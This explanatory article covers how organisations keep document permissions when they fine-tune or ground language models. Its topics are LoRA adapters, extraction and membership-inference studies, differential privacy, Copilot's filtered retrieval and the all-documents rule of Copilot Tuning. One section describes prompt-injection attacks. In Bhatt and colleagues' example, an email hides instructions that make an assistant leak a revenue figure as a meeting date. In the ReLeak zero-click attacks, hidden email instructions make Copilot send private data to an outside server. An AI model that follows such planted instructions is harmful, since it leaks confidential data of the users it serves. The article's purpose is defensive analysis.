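# Enforcing document permissions inside a language model's weights

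## How document permissions work and why fine-tuning loses them

Few organisations let every employee read every document. Payroll staff can open the salary files, for example, and only a few managers can open the plans for a merger. The software that stores the files enforces these limits each time someone tries to open one. A language model trained on the same files has no equivalent check. Training turns the text into numerical weights, and anyone who can query the model can draw on all of them. Researchers working on access control for language models look for ways to preserve the original permissions in the trained model, so that the answers an employee gets are based only on documents that employee may read.

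### Access control lists and permission groups

Storage systems usually use an access control list (ACL) to record which users and groups may read a document, and they check it before opening the file. SharePoint and Google Workspace both keep ACLs. *Position* (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, uses "entity" for anything an ACL can list, whether a person or a group such as a mailing list.

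Groups save work, and many organisations build them around roles. *Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clinic, where doctors, nurses, technicians, office staff and patients may each see a different part of the records. An administrator grants access to the role "nurse" once, and a new nurse gets that access by joining the role, so nobody has to edit thousands of lists.

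For a language model, the useful unit is the set of documents that share the same readers. Such a set is a permission group (Jayaraman and colleagues call it a "security domain"). Take a company with four documents and three employees:

| Document | Contents | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | Staff handbook | Alice, Bob, Charlie |
| D2 | Salary bands | Alice, Charlie |
| D3 | Notes on the next pay round | Alice, Charlie |
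| D4 | Plan to close an office | Alice |

The company has three permission groups: D1, D2 together with D3, and D4. Alice may read from all three, Charlie from two and Bob from one. An assistant can respect these limits through filtered retrieval, which means searching the document store when a user asks a question and passing on only what that user may read. This works because each document is still a file with a list of who may read it.

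### What fine-tuning does to the documents

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, the base model, on a smaller and more specific body of text. Companies do it to give a model their own terminology, house style and specialist knowledge, and to save the cost of pasting long background material into every prompt. The training program feeds the model a document one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and adjusts the weights so that the actual next token becomes more probable. For a text of *n* tokens, the quantity that training pushes down is the loss:

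L(x) = −(1/(n−1)) · Σ log p(xᵢ₊₁ | x₁ … xᵢ), summed over i = 1 to n−1

During fine-tuning, every document changes the same weights. By the end, a given weight holds the sum of thousands of small changes, some from D1 and some from D4, and the file of weights doesn't record which document each change came from. The file therefore has no separate part that D2's ACL could apply to.

Most of the work on permissions uses a cheaper form of fine-tuning called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model consists largely of big matrices of weights. LoRA leaves each chosen matrix W₀ as it was and trains two thin matrices beside it, whose product has the same shape as W₀:

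W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, then B is *d* × *r* and A is *r* × *k*, where the rank *r* is a small number. (Many versions also multiply BA by a fixed scaling factor.) Training B and A instead of the full matrix reduces the number of trained weights from *d* × *k* to *r*(*d* + *k*) (Wang and Li, 2025, *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*). For example, a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 16,777,216 entries. At rank 16, B and A together have 131,072 entries, or 1/128 as many. At rank 64, which Jayaraman and colleagues use, they have 524,288, or 1/32 as many.

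The pair BA is the LoRA adapter. Removing it restores the base model exactly, so a company can keep several adapters for one base model and choose which to load for each question. This makes LoRA attractive for access control. But LoRA alone does not keep documents separate, because a single adapter trained on D1, D2, D3 and D4 mixes them as thoroughly as ordinary fine-tuning does.

### What Bob can get out of the model

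Suppose the company fine-tunes one model on all four documents and gives it to all three employees. Bob still cannot open D2, but he can ask the model what a senior engineer earns. No software opens D2 to produce the answer, so none checks D2's list. Bhatt and colleagues describe this case with an employee outside the personnel department, and conclude that such a model "effectively flattens internal data silos". Bob could also learn the salary without trying to, since he might ask for help with a job advertisement and find the salary band already filled in. Charlie could learn about the office closure in D4 in the same ways.

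An answer can also reveal what D2 says without repeating its wording. For example, "Senior engineers here start a little above 70,000" may share no phrase with D2, so a filter that scans the model's output for sentences from D2 would let it through. Bhatt and colleagues point out that such filtering tools cannot determine whether an answer derives from training documents that the person asking isn't allowed to read.

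Researchers distinguish between memorisation, extraction and membership inference. A model has memorised a training text if its weights hold enough of it to reproduce it or to make it unusually probable. Extraction is getting that text out through the model's answers. Membership inference is testing, from the model's outputs or token probabilities, whether a given text was in the training data.

Extracting data from a fine-tuned model can be easy when the attacker already has the text that came before it. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, trained LoRA adapters for two small models on emails from the energy company Enron. They planted 2,000 emails containing phone numbers among 14,500 others, then gave each model the text before a number and let it continue. Llama-3.2-1B produced the correct number in 33.5%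 of cases when the email had appeared once in training, and in 73.6% when it had appeared five times. For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the rates were 44.8% and 94.4%.

These rates depend heavily on the set-up. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) reports a similar test with email addresses and phone numbers. Using the same Llama model, again with LoRA, the test extracted 16.4% of the items repeated five times in training, 64.4% of those repeated ten times and 94.7% of those repeated twenty times. Part of the gap at five repetitions may arise because the Enron emails have been public for two decades and may already have been in the base models' training data. Still, extraction rose steeply with repetition in both experiments, and a company's important facts tend to recur across its files.

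Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning with LoRA leaks little. Wang and Li fine-tuned GPT-2 models on research papers, sampled 1,000 texts from each model, and ran a plagiarism detector that separates verbatim copying, paraphrase and the reuse of ideas. When they fully fine-tuned the smallest model and repeated each paper twenty times, paraphrase copying passed 50%, which supports the worry about reworded leaks. With LoRA, all three kinds stayed near zero. However, their attacker started from an empty prompt and didn't seek particular information. Bob works at the company and knows what to ask about, so he is closer to the attacker in the email experiments.

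Real records can also leak less than planted ones. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained models to write follow-up plans from 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries. Patients' names appeared only in the input, not in the plans. Given the 50 tokens before a name, Llama-3.2-1B completed it correctly once, as did the untuned base model. When the attacker also supplied the name's first letter, correct completions rose from 25 before fine-tuning to 91 after, but they covered only 15 distinct names in both cases. A name's frequency in the training data explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. A company that trains a model to reproduce its documents should probably expect results closer to those of the email experiments, but the hospital figures suggest that no single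 extraction rate is typical.

Membership inference reveals only whether a text was in the training data, which is less than extraction reveals, but it can still do harm. If Bob could test the sentence "the Leeds office will close in March" and learn that the model was trained on it, he would have the main point of D4. In *LoRA-Leak*, Ran, He and colleagues (2025) compared each text's loss under the fine-tuned model with its loss under the base model. The loss dropped more for texts from the training data. Their best attack against a LoRA-tuned Llama-2 reached an area under the curve of 0.775, which is the chance that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen outside text. Guessing gives 0.5. The attacker had the weights of both models, which an employee with a chat window does not have.

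A good membership score is also a poor guide to what a model will reveal in its answers. Noor and colleagues took a recent membership test that separated training texts from others almost perfectly in several of their models, and used it to predict which training texts an attacker could extract. It scored 0.544, barely above guessing. An organisation that wants to know whether D2 leaks therefore has to try extracting it.

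### Why differential privacy does not solve the problem

The best-known formal protection for training data is differential privacy, a guarantee that the trained model would have come out almost the same without any one record. A training procedure T meets it, with parameters ε and δ, if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results:

Pr[T(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[T(D′) ∈ S] + δ

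A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. In practice, the training program limits how much each example can change the weights and then adds random noise.

This works very well against extraction. At ε = 5, Noor and colleagues recovered none of their planted items in 9,600 attempts across four models, even items repeated fifty times. The loss of accuracy varied by model. On a standard test of whether one sentence follows from another, which has three possible answers, Gemma-2-2B fell from 86.5% to 73.8%, while Llama-3.2-1B fell from 78.8% to 47.4%. Szep and colleagues found that differential privacy cut the output of patients' names by more than 60% on the discharge summaries, but that training was unstable and results varied considerably between runs.

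The guarantee covers one record, which is a problem for permissions because related documents can contain the same information. Ignoring δ, the guarantee for a group of *k* records weakens from e^ε to e^(kε). At ε = 5, adding or removing one document can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to e⁵, about 148. For D2 and D3 together, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000. For fifty related documents, the bound is too large to be useful. The clean result at fifty repetitions is therefore much stronger than the mathematical guarantee, and has been shown only for the attacks that Noor and colleagues tried. It also concerns short strings such as phone numbers, whereas a company's pay policy appears in salary tables, offer letters, budgets and meeting notes, worded differently each time.

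The guarantee could instead cover the whole group. For 200 documents to have a joint ε of 5, each document would need an ε of 0.025, which would require correspondingly more noise. *DOMBA* (Segal, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) cites Ginart and colleagues (2022), who found that protecting a whole body of documents on one topic leaves a model too weak for practical use. Bhatt and colleagues reach the same conclusion for company data.

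Even with better algorithms, differential privacy would not enforce permissions, because it protects a document from everybody, and permissions require a system that answers Charlie and Bob differently. If the guarantee covered D2 and D3 as a group, the model would behave almost as if it had never been trained on them, and Charlie, who may read both, would gain almost nothing from their inclusion.

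### Where the permission check happens

Designs that do treat users differently fall into two families, depending on what makes the decision about Bob.

Parameter isolation keeps what the model learns from each permission group in separate weights. In the simplest version, the company trains one LoRA adapter on D1, another on D2 and D3, and another on D4. When Bob logs in, ordinary software outside the model checks his identity, looks up his permissions and loads only the adapter for D1. However he phrases his question, the weights trained on D2, D3 and D4 are not used to compute the answer. Jayaraman and colleagues build their system this way, and the user can neither see nor alter the software's list of permission groups. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning applies the same idea to whole models, training each one only on documents that all its users may read. Because access is controlled outside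 the model, the protection depends on the login system and on someone having sorted the documents correctly before training. The drawback of isolation is that each set of weights learns from only a fraction of the company's text. Segal and colleagues give the example of an email assistant trained on a single department's emails, which may be too few for it to learn how the organisation writes.

Learned authorisation trains one shared model on all the documents and teaches it to answer or refuse based on a statement of the user's permissions. The model can learn from all of them together, and the company has no adapters to manage. But the weights that hold the salary bands are still active when Bob uses the model. Only its training to refuse stops him from getting the salary bands, and users have often bypassed such training with carefully worded prompts.

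Jayaraman and colleagues tested a cruder form of this approach. They trained one shared adapter on all permission groups, put a label such as "use domain 1" in front of each example, and used the same labels at question time. They then checked whether a membership test could tell the active group's training texts from another group's. With separate adapters, the test's average area under the curve was 0.93 or higher on four of their five datasets. With labels, it was between 0.50 and 0.59, so the label made almost no difference to the model's behaviour. They attributed this to the labels differing by only a token or two. The training also included no examples of refusal, so the result is stronger evidence against using labels alone than against training a model to refuse.

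## Filtering documents before the model sees them: Microsoft 365 Copilot

If a company never trains a model on its restricted documents, the weights contain nothing from them to protect. Employees can still get answers drawn from those documents through filtered retrieval. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, works this way. Microsoft states that it does not train the underlying language models on customers' prompts, answers or files. Alice and Bob can therefore use the same model, and Copilot gives it different text depending on which of them is asking.

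### From the stored file to the answer

Before anyone asks a question, indexing software splits each file into passages and computes a vector for each passage. A vector is a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software stores the passages and vectors in a search index, along with a copy of each document's ACL.

Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes how engineers copied ACLs into such an index for a customer with highly sensitive files. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved text.) A SharePoint file can inherit permissions from the folder or site that contains it, so their program had to work out the effective list of readers for every document. It recorded people and groups by permanent ID, because email addresses change. In the example company, every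 passage from D2 would carry the IDs of Alice and Charlie.

Suppose Bob now asks what a senior engineer earns.

1. Bob signs in. Copilot applies the company's existing login rules, which may require a second proof of identity or an approved device.
2. The search software looks up Bob's ID and the groups he belongs to. It then looks for the passages closest in meaning to his question, but only among those that he or one of his groups may read.
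3. Copilot adds these passages to Bob's question and sends the whole prompt to the language model. Microsoft calls this step grounding.
4. The model writes an answer. Copilot returns it to Bob and keeps a copy in his chat history.

Bob's search finds passages from the staff handbook and nothing from D2. The salary bands are in neither the prompt nor the weights, so he cannot get them out of the model by rephrasing the question. The model might guess a figure from public salary data, but the guess would not be evidence of what D2 contains.

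All this assumes that the search software handles errors safely. Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)* describes how this works in a search service that companies can use to build their own assistants. If the service cannot look up Bob's permissions, it returns an error instead of a partly filtered list. If the application does not pass on Bob's identity, the service returns only documents open to everyone. Until November 2025, two preview versions could return every document in that case. The service also reads at most 1,000 permission entries for a SharePoint file, and it may not enforce any beyond that.

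### Filtering before or after the search

A search normally returns a fixed number of passages, say the ten closest to the question. The software can apply the permissions before it picks the ten, or pick the ten first and then discard those the user isn't allowed to read. Both orders keep restricted text out of the prompt, but filtering afterwards can leave very few passages.

Suppose Bob is allowed to read 2% of the passages in the index, and permissions are unrelated to subject. The chance that he is allowed to read none of the ten closest passages is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. He would usually get an answer based on no company documents, even when the index holds a useful passage that he may read. In practice the chance should be lower, since people mostly ask about their own work. Filtering first avoids the problem, because the search continues until it has found ten passages that Bob may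 read or has run out of them.

Filtering first slows the search. Azure AI Search links similar vectors into a network and moves from neighbour to neighbour, so with a strict filter it has to go further to find enough permitted passages. Microsoft's *Add a filter to a vector query in Azure AI Search* reports that, in tests on an index of one million vectors, filtering first was about 30% slower than filtering afterwards when more than 30% of the documents passed the filter, and about seven times slower when fewer than 2% did. With 100,000 vectors, it was at most about 50% slower, even when fewer than 0.1% passed. The tests used a simple filter, so long ACLs might slow the search more. Microsoft still recommends filtering first, and has made it the default for newer indexes.

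The OpenFGA project, which maintains an open-source permission-checking system, calls filtering after the search the most common approach and says it works well when the search returns a manageable number of candidates. The Microsoft engineers advise against it on security grounds. When the application does the filtering, it receives restricted passages before discarding them, and a bug or a careless log entry could expose them. This objection doesn't apply when the search service filters its own results before returning them.

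### Why a revoked permission needs no retraining

If Charlie moves to another department and loses access to D2 and D3, nobody has to change the model. How soon he stops getting answers from them depends on how he had access. If it came through a group, Azure AI Search looks up his groups when he asks a question, so removing him from the group should be enough, apart from any caching delay. If D2's own ACL named him, the index still holds the old list, and the Microsoft engineers warn that such a user may continue to see the document's content until the next indexing run. Their customer accepted a limited delay, and they suggest shortening it by having SharePoint trigger an update whenever a permission changes. Microsoft also lets Azure customers refresh the permissions for a whole storage container without reading the documents again.

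A model fine-tuned on D2 has no access list to refresh, so the company would have to block Charlie from using the model or train a new one without D2. In either system, Charlie still knows what he has already learned, and with Copilot he also keeps the answers saved in his chat history.

### What Copilot checks, and what it cannot

Microsoft says Copilot can use only data that the signed-in user has permission to access. The user needs at least permission to view a file, and if the file is encrypted, Copilot also respects the usage rights that the encryption gives the user. Microsoft builds one search index for the whole organisation from its SharePoint files, and shows each user results only from files that user can already access. Creating a link that works for everyone in the company does not add a file to this shared index. The file enters an employee's personal index only when that employee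 opens the link.

These checks compare the user with the ACL, so they can't detect an ACL that differs from what the company intended. If someone in payroll saves the salary bands in a folder open to all staff, Bob has permission to view them and Copilot may use them to answer him. The same mistake would put the bands in the wrong permission group in any system that relies on ACLs, including those that separate weights.

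Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks in deploying Copilot. It observes that employees often save files without checking who can read the folder, and that some prefer sharing with large groups to naming individuals. *Fortune* covered the problem in December 2026, after a TikTok comedy sketch in which Copilot finds a restructuring plan and advises an employee to prepare to lose her job. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) traces the real problem to sites shared with the whole company, public links and group memberships that nobody has reviewed for years.

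Before AI assistants, employees could open these files but rarely found them. Finding a salary table in a forgotten folder might have taken hours, and most employees never tried. Copilot can find it in response to an innocent question. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that companies built their permission systems assuming this effort would deter curious people, and that "agents don't get frustrated or tired". Bargury also said that agents had revealed important information to the wrong employees in "many cases", but he named none, and Zenity sells software for monitoring agents. His argument about effort doesn't depend on those cases, though. Microsoft's *Assess and Remediate Data Oversharing for Copilot Readiness* makes the same point, that Copilot does not give users more access but makes their existing access far more visible.

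Two surveys from 2026 suggest that companies worry about Copilot exposing confidential data more than they prepare for it. Both come from vendors of tools for managing Microsoft 365, who have an interest in the result. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports that two-thirds of organisations in CoreView's survey of security leaders had delayed or cancelled Copilot because of this worry, but gives no sample size. Syskit surveyed 327 people responsible for Microsoft 365 at American and British organisations with at least 500 employees. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports that 76% of these organisations had deployed or piloted an AI tool on their Microsoft 365 data, but only 43% of respondents had completed a thorough permission review first.

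In the Syskit survey, 83% of respondents said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data at any moment, but only 4% could produce a complete access report within an hour, and 55% would need a day or longer. The survey also found that 41% left SharePoint sites open to all staff without restrictions.

An administrator who finds an overshared site can restrict it to a chosen group, and Copilot then uses its content only for that group. Excluding the site from search is a cruder fix, because it removes the content from everyone's search results, including those of people who should have access.

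Software errors can also defeat a correct policy. John writes that in February 2026 Microsoft acknowledged a code error that had let Copilot Chat summarise emails labelled confidential, although companies had set rules to prevent it. The emails were in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders, so the error did not show them other people's mail. Microsoft said it had addressed the problem.

### Instructions hidden in an email

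When an assistant reads email, an outsider as well as the person asking might learn too much, because outsiders can send text to the assistant. When Alice asks for help with her inbox, the prompt may contain her request, an email from a stranger and passages from her private files. The model receives all of this as one sequence of text, so if the email contains a sentence that looks like an instruction, the model may follow it. Planting such an instruction is called prompt injection. The stranger has no access to Alice's files, but the assistant searches with Alice's permissions, so every file it retrieves passes the permission check.

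Bhatt and colleagues give an example in which Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting. The message contains hidden instructions for the assistant to look up a project's revenue in millions and propose that number as the date. Alice asks for a draft reply, the assistant finds that the revenue is $7 million, and the draft suggests 7 May. Alice reads it, sees nothing wrong and sends it. Checking the output for confidential figures wouldn't help, since the reply contains only a date. Bhatt and colleagues argue that filters for suspicious emails also fall short, because they catch hidden instructions only some of the time. Alice's manager might legitimately ask for the same revenue figure, and the two requests would differ only in who sent them.

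Researchers have found flaws of this general kind in Copilot. In June 2025, researchers described what they called the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, one that did not require the victim to click on anything. On 3 December 2026, Simonovich (2026) disclosed three more in *ReLeak*, found by the security company Cato Networks. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) summarises how they worked. The attacker sent an email, which the victim did not need to open. When the victim later asked Copilot for something ordinary, Copilot retrieved the email along with other material, and hidden instructions in the email made it send private data to an outside server. Microsoft had documented a block on outgoing traffic that should have prevented this, but it failed. Microsoft patched the flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15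 November 2026, and Cato knew of no real attacks that had used them.

### Checking the rights of everyone involved

Bhatt and colleagues propose a different permission check. Before the assistant gives the model any document, it should confirm that every participant in the exchange may read it. If R(u) is the set of documents that user *u* may read, and the participants are u₁ to uₘ, the model may use only:

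R(u₁) ∩ R(u₂) ∩ … ∩ R(uₘ)

When Alice replies to Charlie, the assistant could use D1, D2 and D3. When she replies to Bob, or to Charlie with Bob in copy, it could use only D1. In a shared document, everyone who can read it counts as a participant. The hidden instruction in Bob's email would then fail, because the assistant could not retrieve the revenue figure for a reply addressed to him. This works however Bob words the instruction, which is its main advantage over trying to detect malicious text.

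The rule also blocks a lot of legitimate work. People often write to outsiders to tell them something from an internal file, such as a price or a delivery date. Bhatt and colleagues therefore let Alice approve the use of a document when she reviews the draft herself, while an assistant that sends replies automatically must leave the document out. With approval, the protection depends on Alice's attention again, and she may get into the habit of clicking "yes".

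ReLeak raises a harder question about who counts as a participant. If Alice asks Copilot to summarise her week, nobody else is obviously taking part, so the rule would permit every file she can read. To stop the attack, the rule would have to treat the sender of each retrieved email as a participant. One message from outside the company could then exclude every internal document from Alice's answer. A practical system might keep outside emails out of any prompt that contains restricted files, but it could not then answer questions that need both.

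Building permissions into the weights would not have prevented these attacks, because Alice is authorised to read the restricted documents. A system with separate adapters would load the adapters for everything she may read, and a model trained to check permissions would find hers valid. In both cases, the hidden instruction would reach a model that can use the restricted information. The attacker might get less precise information, because a model recalls exact figures less reliably from training than from a passage in its prompt, but that weakness is not a dependable safeguard.

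The check on all participants could also apply to weights. Bhatt and colleagues would allow a fine-tuned model in a conversation only if every participant may read all the documents it was trained on. If a sender is from outside the company, the assistant would use a general public model instead. This is less precise than filtering passages, because the software can remove one document from a prompt but not from a trained model.

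### What fine-tuning can add

If filtered retrieval keeps documents separate and follows changes in permissions, a company needs another reason to put its documents into weights. One reason is that retrieval supplies passages, and some of what a company wants from a model isn't in any one passage. A firm's way of writing proposals, for example, is spread over hundreds of proposals. A search might find three for the model to imitate, but fine-tuning can draw on all of them. The same applies to terminology and the conventions in a company's code.

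Shortening prompts can save a lot of money. If a company attaches 2,000 tokens of style rules and definitions to each of 10,000 questions a day, a model that had learned them would have 20 million fewer tokens to read each day. The saving is smaller if the provider charges less for text repeated across prompts.

Researchers disagree more about whether fine-tuning or retrieval is better for supplying facts. Bhatt and colleagues hold that fine-tuning embeds specialist knowledge more effectively, and that retrieval should complement it. They rely on *RAG vs Fine-tuning* (Balaguer and colleagues, 2024), a study of agricultural questions in which fine-tuning raised accuracy by more than 6 percentage points and adding retrieval raised it by another 5. But in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?*, Ovadia and colleagues (2024) found that retrieval consistently beat fine-tuning, both on facts from the model's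 earlier training and on new ones.

The training material probably explains part of the difference. Balaguer and colleagues turned their documents into questions and answers before training, while Ovadia and colleagues mainly trained on plain text. When Ovadia and colleagues gave the model several paraphrases of each fact, it learned more. Both studies used models from 2023 or earlier, so the exact gains may not carry over to current ones. Repetition also weakens permissions, because the email extraction experiments found that repeated items were much easier to extract. If a company repeats its salary bands in training so that the model remembers them, it also makes them easier for Bob to extract.

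For many companies, it makes sense to fine-tune on documents that all staff may read and use retrieval for restricted facts. This fails when the style or expertise the model needs to learn is in restricted files. For example, a legal department may want a model that drafts contracts its way, but only its lawyers may read the old contracts. The department then has to train on restricted documents and control who can use the resulting model.

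## One model for each group of readers: Microsoft Copilot Tuning

A legal department can train a model on its old contracts and keep them private if it gives the model only to lawyers who are allowed to read all of them. Bhatt and colleagues turn this idea into a general rule, and Microsoft uses it in Copilot Tuning, which lets companies fine-tune models on their own files. The permission check applies to the whole model, so an employee can't be given access to only part of it.

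### The all-documents rule

Suppose a company makes a model M by fine-tuning a public base model on a set of documents T. Under the rule, a user *u* may use M only if *u* may read every document in T. If R(u) is again the set of documents that *u* may read, the condition is:

T ⊆ R(u)

Alice and Charlie may therefore use a model trained on D1, D2 and D3. Adding D4 to the training set would bar Charlie from using the model, even though he may read the other three documents, because the weights don't show which document an answer came from.

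The rule works because Charlie could train an equivalent model himself, given enough computing power. The training program computes the weights from the base model, which is public, the documents D1, D2 and D3, which he may read, and some random numbers. So he can't get anything out of the company's model that he couldn't have worked out from documents open to him. This holds for word-for-word extraction, paraphrase, membership inference and attacks that nobody has invented yet, because the argument doesn't depend on how he questions the model.

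The argument holds only if the ACLs are right, so an overshared file can leak through a tuned model just as it can through Copilot's search. Bhatt and colleagues leave ACLs that are wrong or that change after training to future work.

It also assumes that the documents are the only private input. Companies also train on examples that their experts have corrected. If an expert who has read D4 uses it to correct an example, part of D4 enters a model that Charlie may use, and no ACL records this. The same problem arises if the "public" base model was already trained on restricted files.

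Finally, under the rule, anyone allowed to read each file is also allowed to learn whatever the files reveal together. Charlie might get an answer from the model in seconds that would otherwise take him weeks to piece together from a thousand documents. Some companies may mind this for the same reason they mind Copilot finding forgotten files.

### Permissions as a graph

A company can use the rule to check whether a given model is safe for a given user, but it still has to choose the documents and the users. Bhatt and colleagues treat this as a graph problem. They draw a point for each document and one for each reader, and link a document to a reader if the document's ACL lists that reader. In the example company, D1 has three links, D2 and D3 have two each, and D4 has one, for a total of eight.

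A biclique is a set of documents and a set of readers in which every reader has a link to every document. Any biclique therefore gives a model that obeys the rule: train on its documents and give the result to its readers. The example has three bicliques that cannot take another document or reader:

| Who may use the model | Training documents | Links | Document coverage | User coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
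| Alice, Charlie | D1, D2, D3 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 75% | 67% |
| Alice | D1, D2, D3, D4 | 1 × 4 = 4 | 100% | 33% |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | D1 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 25% | 100% |

Document coverage is the share of the company's documents that the model learns from, and user coverage is the share of users who are allowed to use the model. Raising one tends to lower the other, because adding a document can shrink the group of people allowed to read all the documents but can never enlarge it. A single model for the whole company can learn only from documents open to all staff. A separate model for each employee could learn from everything that person is allowed to read, but Bhatt and colleagues consider this far too expensive.

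If an administrator already knows who should have the model, the software selects the documents in one pass through the ACLs, keeping each document that all the chosen users may read.

If the administrator has no preference, Bhatt and colleagues look for the maximum biclique, the one with the most links. In the example, this is Alice and Charlie with D1 to D3. The number of links is only a rough guide to value, because it gives a lunch menu the same weight as a technical manual. A mailing list of 5,000 people may also count as one reader, because an ACL can list a group as a single entry. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that a later version could give more weight to important documents and users.

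### Why the maximum biclique is hard to find

A program can try every set of readers that three employees can form, because there are only seven, but fifty employees can form more than a quadrillion. Bhatt and colleagues cite a proof by Peeters (2003) that the problem is NP-complete. A method that solved every case quickly could also be used to solve many other famous problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

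One of those problems is finding a large group of people in a social network who are all friends with one another. It can be rewritten as a question about permissions. For example, suppose a network has eight people. For each pair of friends, there is a document that everyone except those two may read. There are also four documents that all eight may read.

Any four people chosen as readers share exactly the friendship documents about friendships among the other four. If the other four are all friends with each other, they have six friendships. The readers then share those six documents and the four open ones, so the biclique has 4 × 10 = 40 links. Checking the other possible numbers of readers shows that a biclique with 40 or more links exists only if the network contains four mutual friends. A fast way to find the maximum biclique would therefore find the friends too. The same construction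 works for larger networks, with a different number of open documents.

### Trying each existing access list

Exact search programs exist, but they are slow on graphs with many links, which are common in companies. Bhatt and colleagues therefore use a shortcut. Instead of trying every possible set of readers, their program tries only those that already appear as some document's ACL:

1. Take one distinct ACL, such as Alice and Charlie.
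2. Collect every document that everyone on it may read: here D1, D2 and D3.
3. Add any other reader who may read all the collected documents.
4. Drop the result if it has too few readers or documents for the administrator's minimums. Otherwise multiply the two numbers to get the links.
5. Repeat for the other ACLs and keep the result with the most links.

The third step never adds anyone, because the collected documents always include one whose ACL is exactly the starting set. In the example, the program tries three ACLs, which give 3, 6 and 4 links, and correctly picks Alice and Charlie.

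The shortcut finds the maximum biclique whenever the readers in that biclique are exactly those on some document's ACL. Bhatt and colleagues think this is likely in companies, where a few ACLs usually cover many files. Having few distinct ACLs also keeps the shortcut fast. With a million documents, it makes 500 million comparisons if there are 500 distinct ACLs, and a trillion if every document has its own.

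It can also miss a much larger biclique than the one it returns. Suppose two directors may read 100 project files, and each file is also open to its own project manager. The two directors and the 100 files form a biclique with 200 links. But no file has only the directors on its ACL, so the program never tries them as a pair. It tries each set of two directors and one manager, finds one file for each, and returns a biclique with three links. One extra file open to the directors alone would solve the problem. This mistake reduces coverage but cannot expose a document, since everything the program returns is still a biclique.

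### How Copilot Tuning applies the rule

Chandra (2025), in *Introducing Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning*, announced the product for customers with more than 5,000 Copilot licences. Chandra runs the product and co-wrote Bhatt and colleagues' paper, which reports that Copilot Tuning includes a first version of the paper's method. Microsoft has since paused new tuning to move the feature into Copilot Studio, its tool for building AI assistants. According to Microsoft's notice to customers, reposted in itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft would discard unfinished training runs after 20 August 2026. Microsoft planned a preview of the new version from September and a general release from December 2026. Models that companies had already tuned keep working, and Microsoft's guides from before the pause describe how permissions apply to them.

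The model's builder chooses its readers. In the original version, the builder selected SharePoint files and then the security groups that would get the model. (A security group is a list of users the company keeps in Microsoft's identity system.) Microsoft states that the software left out any file the chosen groups couldn't access and suggested other groups that would let the model learn from more files. If the builder had chosen D1 to D4 and a group containing all three employees, only D1 would have remained. In the early 2026 version, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Tuning Style Editing agent template (early access preview)*, the builder selects a whole folder of examples and either picks security groups or keeps the model private. Administrators decide which employees may tune models.

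According to Microsoft's guide for administrators, Copilot Tuning takes a snapshot of the selected files and their ACLs at the time of tuning. Later changes to the files don't alter the snapshot, so the customer has to retrain the model to include them. The customer's rules for preventing data loss and deleting old files don't apply to the snapshot.

Whether Charlie also loses the model when he loses access to D2 depends on how he loses it. If one payroll group gives him both the documents and the model, removing him from the group should end his access to both, which is a good reason to use groups rather than lists of names. But if someone instead removes the whole group from D2's ACL, the snapshot still has the old ACL, and as Microsoft describes the system, nothing automatically ends Charlie's access to the model.

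The model's owner or an administrator then has to act. The owner can stop sharing the model with Charlie, or the administrator can block the agent, which is the assistant employees use to access the model. Deleting the agent also deletes the model and the snapshot. Charlie can have a tuned model again only after retraining without D2. Microsoft also requires retraining when someone makes a valid request to delete their data under European privacy law. Administrators can also switch off Copilot Tuning for the whole company, but the guide is inconsistent about whether this stops existing agents, so blocking the agent is safer.

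The owner can also share the model with more people at any time. Microsoft doesn't say in the guide whether the software then checks the new users against the ACLs of the training documents. Without that check, Alice could break the all-documents rule by giving Bob access to a model trained on the salary bands. Chandra describes software that automatically compares who can access the data with who can use the model, and Microsoft says that tuned agents honour the ACLs of their training data. Neither says whether the comparison happens again after training.

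Microsoft's *Frontier Tuning* (2026) introduces a newer product from the same team and promises that only people who "could see the underlying data" can access models built from that data. For Charlie, it matters whether this means people who could see the data when the model was trained or people who can see it now.

### What the rule costs

If the company trains only the model with the most links, Bob gets no benefit from tuning. He still has the base model and filtered retrieval, but his model hasn't been trained on any company documents, even the handbook that he may read. Alice gets only part of the benefit, because the model she shares with Charlie wasn't trained on D4. She can still get facts from D4 through retrieval, since Microsoft lets tuned agents search live company data.

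The rule excludes more documents as the number of users grows. The accounting firm EY plans to give a tax assistant built with Frontier Tuning to 75,000 professionals. Under the rule, all 75,000 must be allowed to read every document used to tune the model, which would presumably exclude most client files. That may be acceptable for tax expertise, which the firm's staff largely share, but it would be a much bigger problem for a model that has to learn from confidential client work.

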